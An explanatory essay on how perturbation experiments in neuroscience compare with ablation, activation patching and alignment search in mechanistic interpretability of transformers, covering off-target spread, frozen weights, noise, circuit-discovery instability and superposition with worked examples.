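# Which limits of neural perturbation persist when every network weight and activation is accessible

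## What does a perturbation experiment show, and what is full access?

A perturbation experiment deliberately changes one part of a network to see what follows. Neuroscientists have long damaged, silenced or stimulated brain regions to see how behaviour changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability now do the same kind of experiment on artificial neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple arithmetic units. What such a network does depends on the strengths of the connections between its units. Training on data determines these strengths, so nobody has written down the algorithm that the network runs, and the researchers try to recover it by examining the inside of the trained network.

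Perturbation experiments on brains and on artificial networks have similar designs, but they give the experimenter different amounts of access. In a brain the tools are coarse and most of the activity goes unrecorded, while in an artificial network the experimenter can read and overwrite every weight and activation. How much this access helps depends on what a perturbation can show.

### Needed, and enough

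If a behaviour fails when neuroscientists silence a part, they conclude that the part is necessary for the behaviour. If the behaviour appears when they stimulate the part, they conclude that the part is sufficient to bring it about.

*What can we learn from inactivation studies?* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) compares the main ways of silencing tissue. A lesion removes it permanently. Drugs such as muscimol quiet a region for minutes to several days and reach as far as they diffuse. Optogenetics uses light to control neurons that carry a genetically added light-sensitive protein, and can act within milliseconds. Electrical stimulation usually does the opposite of silencing, using current from an electrode to drive the neurons near its tip. In a classic lesion result described in *Towards causal mechanisms of consciousness through focused transcranial brain stimulation*, destroying the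 amygdala of rhesus macaques abolished their aggressive behaviour. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* cites classic stimulation experiments on area MT, a visual region whose neurons respond to motion in particular directions. Altering their responses changes the direction of motion that the animal perceives.

In The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study...*, Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University, explains the problem with reading such results strictly. In logic, P is sufficient for Q if P alone guarantees Q. A brainstem structure that researchers call sufficient for a mouse's cries does not guarantee them, since the mouse also needs vocal cords and lungs. The objection is more serious deeper in the brain. Whether activating area X produces behaviour Y depends on the state of every circuit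 in between, and the experimenter has usually recorded very little of that state. A slightly different set-up puts those circuits in a different state, and the same area may no longer look sufficient.

Whether a brain area is necessary depends on the task. Slonina and colleagues describe animals that had learned to tell rising frequency sweeps from falling ones. Loss of auditory cortex impairs them severely when both sweeps cover the same frequencies, but only mildly when the ranges partly overlap, because the animals can then identify a sweep by its first or last frequency, a method that relies less on the cortex. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* also points out that most studies alter one element at a time. Such studies can make a part seem unnecessary when it matters only in combination with another.

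Several papers discuss whether perturbation results should be described in terms of necessity and sufficiency. Gomez-Marin (2016), in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, criticised training that treats necessity and sufficiency as the standard. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, called the phrase misapplied logic, and Anderson and Sternberg (2019) answered them in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*. Whichever words one prefers, the result is conditional, because the experiment shows that changing the part changed the behaviour in this animal, on this task, with the rest of the brain in whatever state it was in.

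### The parts of a transformer

Most of the artificial networks at issue are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every token that could come next. At each token position it holds a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes it from layer to layer. The usual name for this vector is the residual stream. Every layer adds something to it. In the notation of McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a study from Google DeepMind,

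$$z_t^{l} = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}$$

where $z_t^{l}$ is the residual stream at position $t$ after layer $l$, $a_t^{l}$ is what the layer's attention heads add, and $m_t^{l}$ is what its MLP adds.

An attention head carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Each layer has several heads working in parallel, and nothing else in the network moves information between positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a small network that works on the vector at a single position. After the last layer, the transformer rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities. Because each layer only adds to the vector, we can split a logit into each layer's contribution if we hold the rescaling factor fixed. The model that McGrath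 and colleagues studied has 32 such layers and about 7 billion weights.

A network's weights are its connection strengths. Training sets them, and after that they are the same for every input. The activations are the values its units take while processing a particular input, so they change from one input to the next. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to the contents of memory while it runs. A reverse engineer who looks at raw memory finds no variable names and has to work out where one variable stops and the next begins. In a network, one variable may be spread over many units, and one unit may hold pieces of several variables.

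### What full access allows

Full access means being able to read every weight and activation, set any of them to any value, and rerun the same input from the same state. An experimenter can then record a whole run, overwrite a single activation halfway through and let the computation continue, or copy an activation from a run on one text into a run on another. The network is unchanged afterwards. Anyone who holds the weights has full access, unlike someone who can only send text to a company's model over the internet.

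In *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2023) describes artificial neural networks as "completely observable and controllable" and recommends them to neuroscientists for that reason. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) go further in *Causal Abstraction*. They argue that researchers can subject claims about a deep learning model's structure to the strictest experimental tests, because they can measure and set its smallest variables with perfect precision, which they cannot do with weather, brains or economies.

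McGrath and colleagues concede that, in an obvious sense, the low-level causal facts about a network are already known, since the weights and the arithmetic account for everything it does. A description that a person can follow is still missing. They see this as nearly the reverse of ordinary causal research, where the variables have familiar meanings (smoking, income, rainfall) but the links between them are in doubt. In a network, the links are certain, but the variables other than the input and output have no evident meaning.

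### Total, direct and indirect effects

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that computes its value from the variables that feed it. The causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it feeds. Working out this graph is a large part of brain research, but in a feedforward network the program already specifies it because, as McGrath and colleagues put it, "the compute graph is the causal graph".

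The do-operation, written $do(Z = z')$, replaces the rule for a variable $Z$ with the constant $z'$. Everything downstream of $Z$ is then recomputed, while upstream variables keep their values. This differs from selecting inputs on which $Z$ happens to equal $z'$, because those inputs would also differ from the original in other ways.

Write $Y(u)$ for the output on input $u$, and $Y(u \mid do(\ldots))$ for the output on the same input after an intervention. Let $z$ be the value that a component $Z$ normally has on $u$, and let $z'$ be its value on some other input $u'$. Let $M$ stand for all the other components between input and output, with values $m(u)$ on the original input and $m(u')$ on the other one. McGrath and colleagues then define three quantities:

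$$\text{total effect} = Y(u \mid do(Z = z')) - Y(u)$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(u \mid do(Z = z',\ M = m(u))) - Y(u)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = Y(u \mid do(Z = z,\ M = m(u'))) - Y(u)$$

The total effect of changing $Z$ is the change in the output when everything downstream can respond. The direct effect is the change in the output when the experimenter holds all other components at their original values. The indirect effect is the change in the output when $Z$ keeps its original value but the other components take the values they would have if $Z$ had changed.

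A three-node network is small enough to compute by hand. Suppose component $A$ copies the input, component $B$ equals $2A$, and the output is $Y = 3A + B$. When the input is 1, $A$ is 1, $B$ is 2 and $Y$ is 5. When the input is 0, all three are 0. The perturbation keeps the input at 1 but replaces $A$ with 0, its value on the other input.

- Total effect: $B$ recomputes and becomes 0, so $Y = 0$. The effect is $0 - 5 = -5$.
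- Direct effect: $B$ stays at 2, so $Y = 0 + 2 = 2$. The effect is $2 - 5 = -3$.
- Indirect effect: $A$ stays at 1 and $B$ goes to 0, so $Y = 3 + 0 = 3$. The effect is $3 - 5 = -2$.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because this network only adds. If the last rule is changed to $Y = A \times B$, the output on input 1 is 2. Setting $A$ to 0 then gives a total effect of −2, but the direct and indirect effects are also −2 each. *Causal Abstraction* measures the direct and indirect effects from the altered output instead of the original one. By its formulas, both are 0 in the multiplying network, though the total is still −2. Transformers also multiply (an attention head scales the information it moves by a factor that depends on the input), so a figure for a "direct effect" means little without the formula used to calculate it.

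An indirect effect can also oppose the direct effect. If $B$ rose whenever $A$ fell, the rise would cancel part of the direct effect and make $A$ look less important than it is, as happens in self-repair.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces a component's output so that it no longer carries its usual information. The replacement may be zeros, an average over many inputs or the value from an unrelated input, and the choice can change the result. If the experimenter lets the rest of the network respond and then measures the change in the network's output, the result is a total effect. Geiger and colleagues compare ablation to lesion studies. In both cases, if performance drops, the component was presumably involved.

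Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another input, which the experimenter chooses. McGrath and colleagues use prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which a good model completes with "baseball". Suppose the experimenter copies one activation from a run with a basketball player's name into the run with Wagner's. If the answer changes to "basketball", the copied activation carried something that determines the sport. If the answer doesn't change, either the information is elsewhere or other components outweighed the copied activation.

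An ablation thus tests whether the network can work without a component. A patch comes closer to testing sufficiency, but Lindsay's warning about brains also applies to it. The patched activation produced "basketball" while every other component was processing a prompt about an athlete's sport. With another prompt, the same activation might have no effect. Unlike in a brain, the experimenter can record all of those other components and test how much the result depends on them.

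### Interchange interventions and alignment search

An interchange intervention is the same operation as a patch, and Geiger and colleagues propose treating the terms as synonyms. Experiments described by the longer name usually also test a prediction. The experimenter writes down a candidate algorithm as a small causal model and pairs each of its intermediate variables with some part of the network. The experimenter then runs both on a base input and makes the corresponding swap in each, replacing a value with the one computed from a source input. If the algorithm and the network give the same answer after the swap, the pairing has passed one test.

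Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, work through a case with two hidden units. The candidate algorithm stores two truth values and answers "true" only if both are true. The network codes true as 1 and false as 0, and computes

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

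The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8, and gets all four possible inputs right. If the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, true), swapping the first variable gives the algorithm two trues, so it answers "true". In the network, the same swap takes $h_1 = 0.60$ from the source and keeps $h_2 = 0.94$ from the base. Their sum is 1.54, so the network answers "false". The network therefore does not match the algorithm unit by unit, even though it gives the same answers on all four inputs.

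The problem is the choice of units. The hidden layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each unit holds a mixture of both. Rotating the pair back by the same angle makes the first coordinate exactly equal to the first input. The same swap on that coordinate gives a sum of 1.88 and the answer "true".

Alignment search finds such a rotation by training. (The full name is distributed alignment search, or DAS.) In the matrix form that Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, use, with a rotation $R$ as the transformation, the activation vector after the swap is

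$$\hat{h} = R^{-1}\big((I - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that selects the rotated coordinates assigned to the variable. The formula rotates both vectors, takes the selected coordinates from the source and the rest from the base, and rotates the result back. The network then continues from $\hat{h}$. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the network's answers after these swaps agree with the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's own weights stay frozen.

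Interchange accuracy (in the literature, interchange intervention accuracy or IIA) is the score that results. Over $N$ interchanges,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's output after interchange } i = \text{algorithm's output after interchange } i\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they do not. If base and source are always the same input, no swap changes anything and the score reduces to how often network and algorithm agree on plain inputs. Interchange accuracy therefore extends an ordinary behavioural comparison to situations that the experimenter has created inside the network.

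The method was first tested on a puzzle about four objects. The right answer is "true" if the first two objects match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. On a small trained network that solved the puzzle perfectly, alignment search reached an interchange accuracy of 100% for this algorithm. A brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 60%, where guessing gives 50%.

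### Three claims of different strength

Results of this sort can end up supporting quite different statements, and papers do not always mark the step from one to the next.

- An edit changed an output. Someone set this activation to that value on this prompt, and "baseball" became "basketball".
- A component does a job in normal operation. When the model answers the baseball question with nobody interfering, this attention head is what brings the sport to the last position.
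- The network implements a given algorithm. It computes whether the first pair is equal, computes whether the second pair is equal, and compares the results.

With full access, a claim about an edit's effect is about as secure as an empirical claim can be, since anyone with the weights can rerun the experiment. A claim about a component's function also requires that the edited state resemble states the network reaches by itself, and that the rest of the network has not hidden the effect or produced a misleading one. Both premises can be tested, and sometimes they are false.

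Only the claim about the algorithm is in dispute, and its defenders offer a precise criterion for it. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) holds that researchers are "licensed to claim" an algorithm as a faithful interpretation if its causal mechanisms abstract those of the network under a particular pairing of variables with representations. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an algorithm with 100% interchange accuracy is an exact abstraction of the network, and a lower score gives the degree to which the abstraction is approximate. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) also measures faithfulness by interchange accuracy.

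However, the criterion covers every input and every matching intervention. Geiger and colleagues could check all of them in a hand-built network for the four-object puzzle with only three possible shapes, but even that meant 81 plain inputs, 6,561 swaps from one source input and 531,441 swaps from two. Nobody can list every input of a language model, so a reported accuracy of 100% there covers only the inputs that were tested. Grant and colleagues add that a swap can put the network into a state it never reaches on its own, and that such a state can produce the predicted answer through a route the network doesn't normally use.

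A perfect score can also leave open what the network has computed. In the study that introduced alignment search, Geiger, Wu and colleagues also trained BERT, a 12-layer transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. The search found a part of the ninth layer that behaved, with 100% interchange accuracy, like a variable for whether one word entails the other ("taxi" entails "car"). They then searched inside that part with a second rotation, and it split almost cleanly, with 97 to 98% accuracy, into two pieces that each held the identity of one word. BERT had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. The four-object network had also scored 100% on the first search, but the second search stayed at chance, so that network did seem to represent equality as a quantity of its own.

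## Which limits of brain perturbation does full access remove?

Olah's short essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) takes an optimistic view, arguing that artificial networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can record how every neuron responds to millions of inputs, without recording noise, and return later to the same, unchanged neurons. They can read the strength of every connection, whereas even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would leave the strengths unknown. They can delete or rewrite any neuron. They can also all study the same network. Olah's collaborators all know neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, as a car detector, and anyone with a copy of the network can examine it.

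The essay lists two further advantages. First, a program can start from random noise and adjust an image step by step until it strongly excites a chosen neuron, so whatever appears in the image is there because it raised the neuron's response. Second, image networks of this type apply copies of the same neuron at every place in the picture, so early vision in InceptionV1 has only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million neurons in the human primary visual cortex, V1.

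Even so, Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, note that people still often call these networks black boxes. Full access removes some limits of brain experiments entirely and others only in part:

| Limit | In brains | With full access | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread from the tool | Light scatters, drugs diffuse | Gone | Nothing |
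| Spread through connections | Firing changes in untargeted tissue | Still there, but open to recording and blocking | Blocking it creates artificial states |
| Readjustment after damage | Hours to days | None while the weights are frozen | Every ablation is a sudden loss |
| Sampling | About 10,000 neurons at once | Every activation | Inputs that nobody has tried |
| Noise | Responses vary from trial to trial | Reruns agree, apart from rounding | Effects differ between prompts and settings |
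| Resolution | Silencing reaches about 1 mm | Exact control of single numbers | Doubt about which unit to edit |

### Silencing one spot of cortex

Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporal constraints on optogenetic inactivation in cortical circuits*, compared eight optogenetic methods in awake mice to measure how finely an experimenter can silence brain activity. Some methods put light-sensitive pumps or channels into pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, so that light silences them directly. Others make inhibitory neurons excitable by light, and these then silence their neighbours.

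The team first mapped how far light spread in the brain by shining a laser beam 0.4 mm wide onto brains whose neurons carried a fluorescent protein and measuring how much of the protein it bleached. Blue light fell to half its intensity about 135 micrometres to the side and 300 micrometres down. Orange light went much deeper and lit a volume 28 times as large as blue light did.

They then recorded firing at various distances from the beam. Near its centre, the more sensitive methods removed over 80% of the pyramidal neurons' spikes at low laser power. But the silencing reached about 1 mm sideways, roughly a tenth of the length of a mouse brain and several times further than the blue light itself. It was about as wide with orange light as with blue. The silencing was most confined when they injected a virus that made inhibitory neurons light-sensitive only in a patch 0.5 mm across. Even then,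 with 90% of the spikes gone at the centre, the effect was still half as strong about 0.5 mm away.

Li and colleagues attribute most of this spread to the cortex. Cortical neurons excite one another, so when one patch is silenced, its neighbours receive less input and fire less, which reduces the input to their own neighbours. Several measurements fit this explanation. At the lowest laser power, the light did not activate inhibitory neurons a millimetre away, yet pyramidal neurons there still fired less. Silencing 2 mm from the beam lagged silencing at the centre by 10 milliseconds, as expected if it passed from cell to cell. When a wide beam drove nearly all the inhibitory neurons of one type, those neurons fired less over a range of intensities, because the pyramidal cells that normally excite them had gone quiet.

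Firing also rebounded above its normal rate after the laser went off, by about 10% after half a second of silencing and by more than 30% after four seconds, and took hundreds of milliseconds to settle. An animal's mistake just after the silencing might therefore come from the rebound. Similarly, silencing a region next to the one a behavior depends on can impair that behavior, so researchers may attribute it to the wrong region.

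Firing outside the target does not always fall. Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, silenced excitatory neurons in the upper layers of V1 in two monkeys while the animals tried to detect striped patterns on a screen. Under the beam, average firing dropped from 18.1 to 11.6 spikes per second. About 300 micrometres away, the team recorded 214 units (single neurons or small groups) whose firing changed when the light was on, and these responded in four ways:

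- 42.5% fired less at every contrast of the pattern.
- 28.5% fired more when the pattern was faint and less when it was strong.
- 20.1% fired less when the pattern was faint and more when it was strong.
- 8.9% fired more at every contrast.

Stray light does not explain these changes. Suppression took 93 milliseconds to appear at the distant site, compared with 31 under the beam, and the distant neurons' activity did not change when the screen was blank.

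The mixture affected the monkeys' behavior. In ten sessions, most of the distant units fired less at every contrast, and the monkeys reported the faintest patterns on 9.3% of trials with the light on, compared with 19.5% with it off. In the other eleven sessions, the distant responses were mixed, and detection did not change consistently for the group as a whole. An experimenter who checked only that the target had gone quiet could have drawn opposite conclusions from the two sets of sessions about whether this patch of V1 matters for the task.

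### Two kinds of spread

The millimetre that Li and colleagues measured combines two kinds of spread. One comes from the apparatus, because light scatters, drugs diffuse, and current from an electrode reaches fibres passing nearby. The other comes from the network, because the neurons that the tool directly affects change the activity of other neurons.

Better tools reduce only the first kind. *Advantages, Pitfalls, and Developments of All Optical Interrogation Strategies of Microcircuits* (Papaioannou and Medini, 2022) reviews holographic stimulation, which splits a laser into many small beams and can drive hundreds of individually chosen neurons. Some light still falls on the branches of neighbouring cells, though researchers can limit the effect by using genetic methods to keep the light-sensitive protein near the cell body. Even with exact targeting, the chosen neurons send their extra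 spikes to every cell they connect to.

Artificial networks have no spread from the apparatus. Setting one activation to zero leaves every other value in its layer unchanged. Spread through connections remains, because later layers compute their values from the altered one, as $B$ did from $A$ in the three-node example.

With full access, an experimenter can record this spread everywhere by subtracting the activations of the ordinary run from those of the altered run. They can also block it by holding every component outside a chosen route at its original value, as in measuring a direct effect. Neither is possible in a brain. To block the spread in Andrei and colleagues' monkeys, an experimenter would have had to force each neuron around the target to fire exactly as it would have without the light.

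Spread is also simpler in a transformer because it goes only one way. Within a single pass, an edit can affect only later layers, at the same position in the text or at later ones. It can't come back and change the input of the component that the experimenter edited, so nothing like the inhibitory neurons that fell quiet when the laser drove them can happen there. (When a model writes text, each new word becomes input for the next pass, and an edit can then affect everything that follows.)

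However, blocking keeps all the other components at their old values after one has changed, a combination that the network may never produce by itself.

### Sudden loss and permanent loss

The spread of a perturbation's effects through connections can also make a part look essential when it isn't. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues showed this in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015) by comparing sudden silencing with permanent damage to the same brain areas.

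Otchy and colleagues studied rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, each with its own precise sequence of paw movements. Earlier work had found that rats keep this skill after permanent damage to motor cortex. But when the team injected a small dose of the silencing drug muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, their performance collapsed and their paw movements became disordered, even in the rat with the weakest dose. The team later destroyed that rat's motor cortex, tested it ten days afterwards, and saw no effect on the skill. Stimulating motor cortex with light for as little as 50 milliseconds also disrupted the presses.

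The second experiment used zebra finches, whose song circuit is better known. A small area called Nif sends excitatory input to another area, HVC, which sets the timing of the song. Five birds with Nif destroyed on both sides resumed singing two days later, and their songs were much as before. In five other birds, the team silenced Nif with muscimol. These birds sang within about 20 minutes, but produced the unstructured babble of young birds, or of adults that have lost HVC. The same dose injected above Nif, and closer to HVC, left the song intact, so the babble was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

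To see what happened in the hours after a lesion, the team destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current while recording from HVC. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, HVC activity immediately fell sharply, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. HVC's background activity recovered over several hours. By the second day the song had recovered, and so, on average, had the pattern of HVC activity during singing. HVC activity changed more in birds that had lost more of Nif.

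Otchy and colleagues explain the recovery with a model of HVC as a chain of neurons, each of which sets off the next and receives input from Nif. Without that input, many neurons no longer reach their firing threshold, so activity moves along the chain more slowly and often stops early. If each neuron then gradually adjusts its threshold to restore its usual firing rate, the chain works again. The model implied that birds would sing more slowly and break off early just after a lesion, and they did. Other mechanisms are possible, but practice is unlikely to be one, since the birds and rats recovered their own individual songs and movements without it.

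The paper distinguishes two roles a brain area can have. An area is instructive if it supplies information or computation that the rest of the system needs and cannot get elsewhere. An area is permissive if the behaviour needs its activity at that moment but does not need information from it. Nif and motor cortex were permissive for these two skills, but sudden silencing alone would have made them look instructive.

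### Frozen weights

Networks under study have frozen weights, so their units don't adjust their thresholds in the hours after an ablation. Every ablation therefore resembles a muscimol injection rather than a lesion studied after the brain has recovered.

A single unit is enough to show the danger. Suppose a unit adds two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and outputs whatever exceeds a threshold of 1.5:

$$y = \max(0,\ a + b - 1.5)$$

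Input $a$ is always 1. Input $b$ is 1 if the current word is a verb and 0 otherwise, so $y$ is 0.5 for verbs and 0 for other words. If we set $a$ to zero, the sum never exceeds 1 and $y$ is always 0. The network can no longer detect verbs, although $a$ carried no information about them. In Otchy and colleagues' terms, $a$ is permissive. Lowering the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 would fully restore the unit's output, and the model HVC neurons make roughly this adjustment after Nif is gone.

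In a network the experimenter can make that correction immediately by replacing $a$ with its average over many inputs. The average here is 1, so the unit still detects verbs, and the experimenter correctly concludes that $a$ gave the unit no information. Similarly, replacing a transformer component's output with its average is equivalent to removing the component and adding a constant vector to the residual stream, which shifts the threshold of every later unit by a fixed amount (ignoring the rescaling of the stream). Replacing the output with zeros instead also removes a constant that later layers depend on.

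Replacing a component's activation with its average corrects only for the constant part of what is missing, and the average may be a value that the component never takes, so the ablation is still not equivalent to a healed lesion. An experimenter could also train the damaged network until it recovered, but this would change weights throughout the network and give it practice that the recovering rats and birds never had. Recovery would then show that a network can do the task without the component, but not what the component did in the original network.

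Frozen weights do not rule out self-repair, though, because later components still respond to the loss within the same run.

### Which neurons and which inputs

Even the best recordings cover a small part of a brain. Papaioannou and Medini cite electrode probes with several thousand recording sites that record about 10,000 neurons at once. Calcium imaging uses a microscope to detect calcium entering active neurons, and some custom-built microscopes cover 25 square millimetres of cortex. However, standard microscopes scan at most about 60 times a second, and the calcium signal takes hundreds of milliseconds to fade, so the timing is 10 to 100 times coarser than with electrodes. Calcium imaging also usually doesn't reach the deepest layers of the cortex, and when used on whole networks it misses input too weak to make a neuron fire.

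These gaps matter for perturbation because, as Lindsay pointed out, an area's effect depends on the state of circuits that nobody has recorded. Artificial networks don't have this problem, because a researcher can save every activation from a run, or repeat the run later to record any that weren't saved.

Researchers still have to sample inputs, and each experiment covers a few hundred or a few thousand texts. Computing time also limits how many interventions a study can run. Measuring the effect of every connection exactly takes two passes through the network per connection per prompt, which adds up to a lot of computation in a large model.

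### Noise

Living neurons respond differently to the same stimulus from trial to trial. By Andrei and colleagues' figures, a unit firing at 18.1 spikes per second fires about 5.4 spikes during a 300-millisecond stimulus, and about 3.5 with the light on. If the variance of the spike count equals its mean, a common approximation in neuroscience, the count without the light has a standard deviation of about 2.3 spikes. The drop of 1.9 is smaller than that, too small to detect reliably on one trial. The experimenter has to average over many trials, during which the animal tires or its attention drifts.

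A network gives the same response to the same input every time, apart from rounding differences. Computers round after each step, so the order in which a chip adds numbers can change the last digits. In ordinary double precision, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

People who use a model over the internet can get different answers to the same question even when the service always chooses the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to batching, in which a server processes many users' requests together and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), the company's engineers sent one request to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times and got 80 different answers, which first diverged at around the 103rd token.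 After they rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 answers were identical.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The answers varied here too, but the top token's probability barely varied with 32-bit arithmetic.

Rounding matters little in most perturbation experiments. It changes an answer when two tokens are almost tied, and the rest of a long text then continues from the changed word. When an experimenter reads the logits after a single pass, on one machine with a fixed batch size, rounding normally changes only their last digits.

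### Variation between prompts and settings

Even without noise, the same ablation can matter a great deal on one prompt and hardly at all on the next, and repeating the run gives the same two results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measured how large this variation is and how it affects circuit discovery, the search for the part of a network responsible for a behaviour. Circuit discovery programs usually score each connection by how much patching it changes the output, average the scores over a set of prompts, and keep the highest-scoring connections.

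Méloux and colleagues first computed exact scores in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. If the effect averages 1, values of 0.5 and 1.5 on individual prompts are ordinary.

This alone isn't much of an obstacle, because with a standard deviation of half the mean, 100 independent prompts fix the average to within about 5%. But two later steps make the problem worse. Exact scores take so much computation that most programs estimate them from gradients, and the standard deviation of these estimates often exceeds their mean. The program then applies a cut-off, so a connection with a score near it can be in the circuit for one set of prompts and out of it for another.

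To see the combined result, the team drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either:

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Averaged over three models and three tasks, the overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72 of them.

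Changing the method had larger effects. In a version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion weights, the team varied how the program estimated and averaged the scores and which replacement values it used. On a task where the model has to continue a sentence with a later year than the one mentioned, one setting gave a circuit of 10 connections and another gave one of 28. They shared three of their 35 distinct connections, an overlap of 0.086. The two circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, so accuracy is not a reason to prefer either.

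Another comparison is weaker evidence, though it looks just as striking. On a task about working out who receives something in a story, two circuits shared only one connection. They had just 6 and 9 connections, and each disagreed with the full model on 69% of prompts. Neither circuit explains the behaviour, so we can learn little about the model from how they differ.

Some of the instability comes from the estimates. A standard method averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs, giving each step the same weight. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) instead weighted each step by how far the activation moved in that step. Across fresh samples of prompts, the new method's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as the old method's, and they reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

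Two other papers report even more stable results. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the circuits that four models use to distinguish living from non-living things. Three random sets of prompts gave circuits with overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0, although three sets is a small number. *Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps only components that appear reliably when the program randomly deletes part of the data. The resulting circuits hardly changed over 40 repetitions on each of 100 image categories.

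The same approach works for the analyst's choices. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) pruned the same graph of a model's features with nine different pairs of thresholds. The resulting circuits overlapped by only about a third on average. Parekh then kept the connections that survived all nine prunings, a set roughly 40 times smaller than all the circuits combined. Patching the features in this set shifted the output 57% as far as patching every feature in the combined circuits.

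Better statistics will not remove all of the variation, because some of it is in the model. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in a grammar task that involves matching verbs to singular or plural subjects. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the prompt's wording, and the groups had almost nothing in common. Averaging over both wordings would give a circuit that the model doesn't use for either. Méloux and colleagues found paraphrasing much less disruptive, with an average overlap of 0.799, but they did not paraphrase the grammar task's prompts. Wu and colleagues report the same dependence on wording in the other two tasks, so the disagreement is probably due in part to method. Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts.

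The choice of replacement values also changes the result. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted the input with random noise, the circuit they found changed with the strength of the noise. Weak and strong noise test the model under different conditions, so there is no reason to expect the same components to matter for both.

A neuroscientist has the same problem of choosing stimuli, and also has to deal with noise from the animal and the equipment. With full access, the experimenter can at least measure how much a result depends on such choices. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should count as stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets, but their own average was 0.561.

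### Choosing the unit

The resolution problem also persists, in a different form. An experimenter can set any neuron to any value, but a single neuron may be the wrong unit to change. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Even an exact edit that silenced only this neuron would disturb how the network handles both cats and cars.

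The same article describes the car detector in layer 4c, which combines windows in the upper part of the image with wheels in the lower part. In the next layer, however, the network spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. In this arrangement, which researchers call superposition, the network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space. This works as long as few features are active at once, and a picture rarely activates all of them.

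Three features in two neurons are enough to see the consequence. Give them directions 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

When one feature is present, the two neurons take the values of its direction. To read each feature, a later layer multiplies each neuron's value by the matching component of that feature's direction, adds the products, and sets negative sums to zero. If only $f_2$ is present, the later layer reads 1 for $f_2$ and 0 for the other two, so it recovers all three features correctly from two neurons.

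Setting the second neuron to zero leaves feature 1 intact. But if feature 2 is present, the neurons hold $(-0.5, 0)$, and the later layer reads 0.25 for both feature 2 and feature 3, so it no longer distinguishes them. An experimenter might conclude that the second neuron represents feature 2, or feature 3, when its function is to separate them.

Setting the first neuron to zero removes feature 1 completely, because that neuron points exactly along feature 1. But it also lowers the readings for features 2 and 3 from 1 to 0.75. So even an experimenter who has found the right direction cannot set it to zero on every input without weakening the other features.

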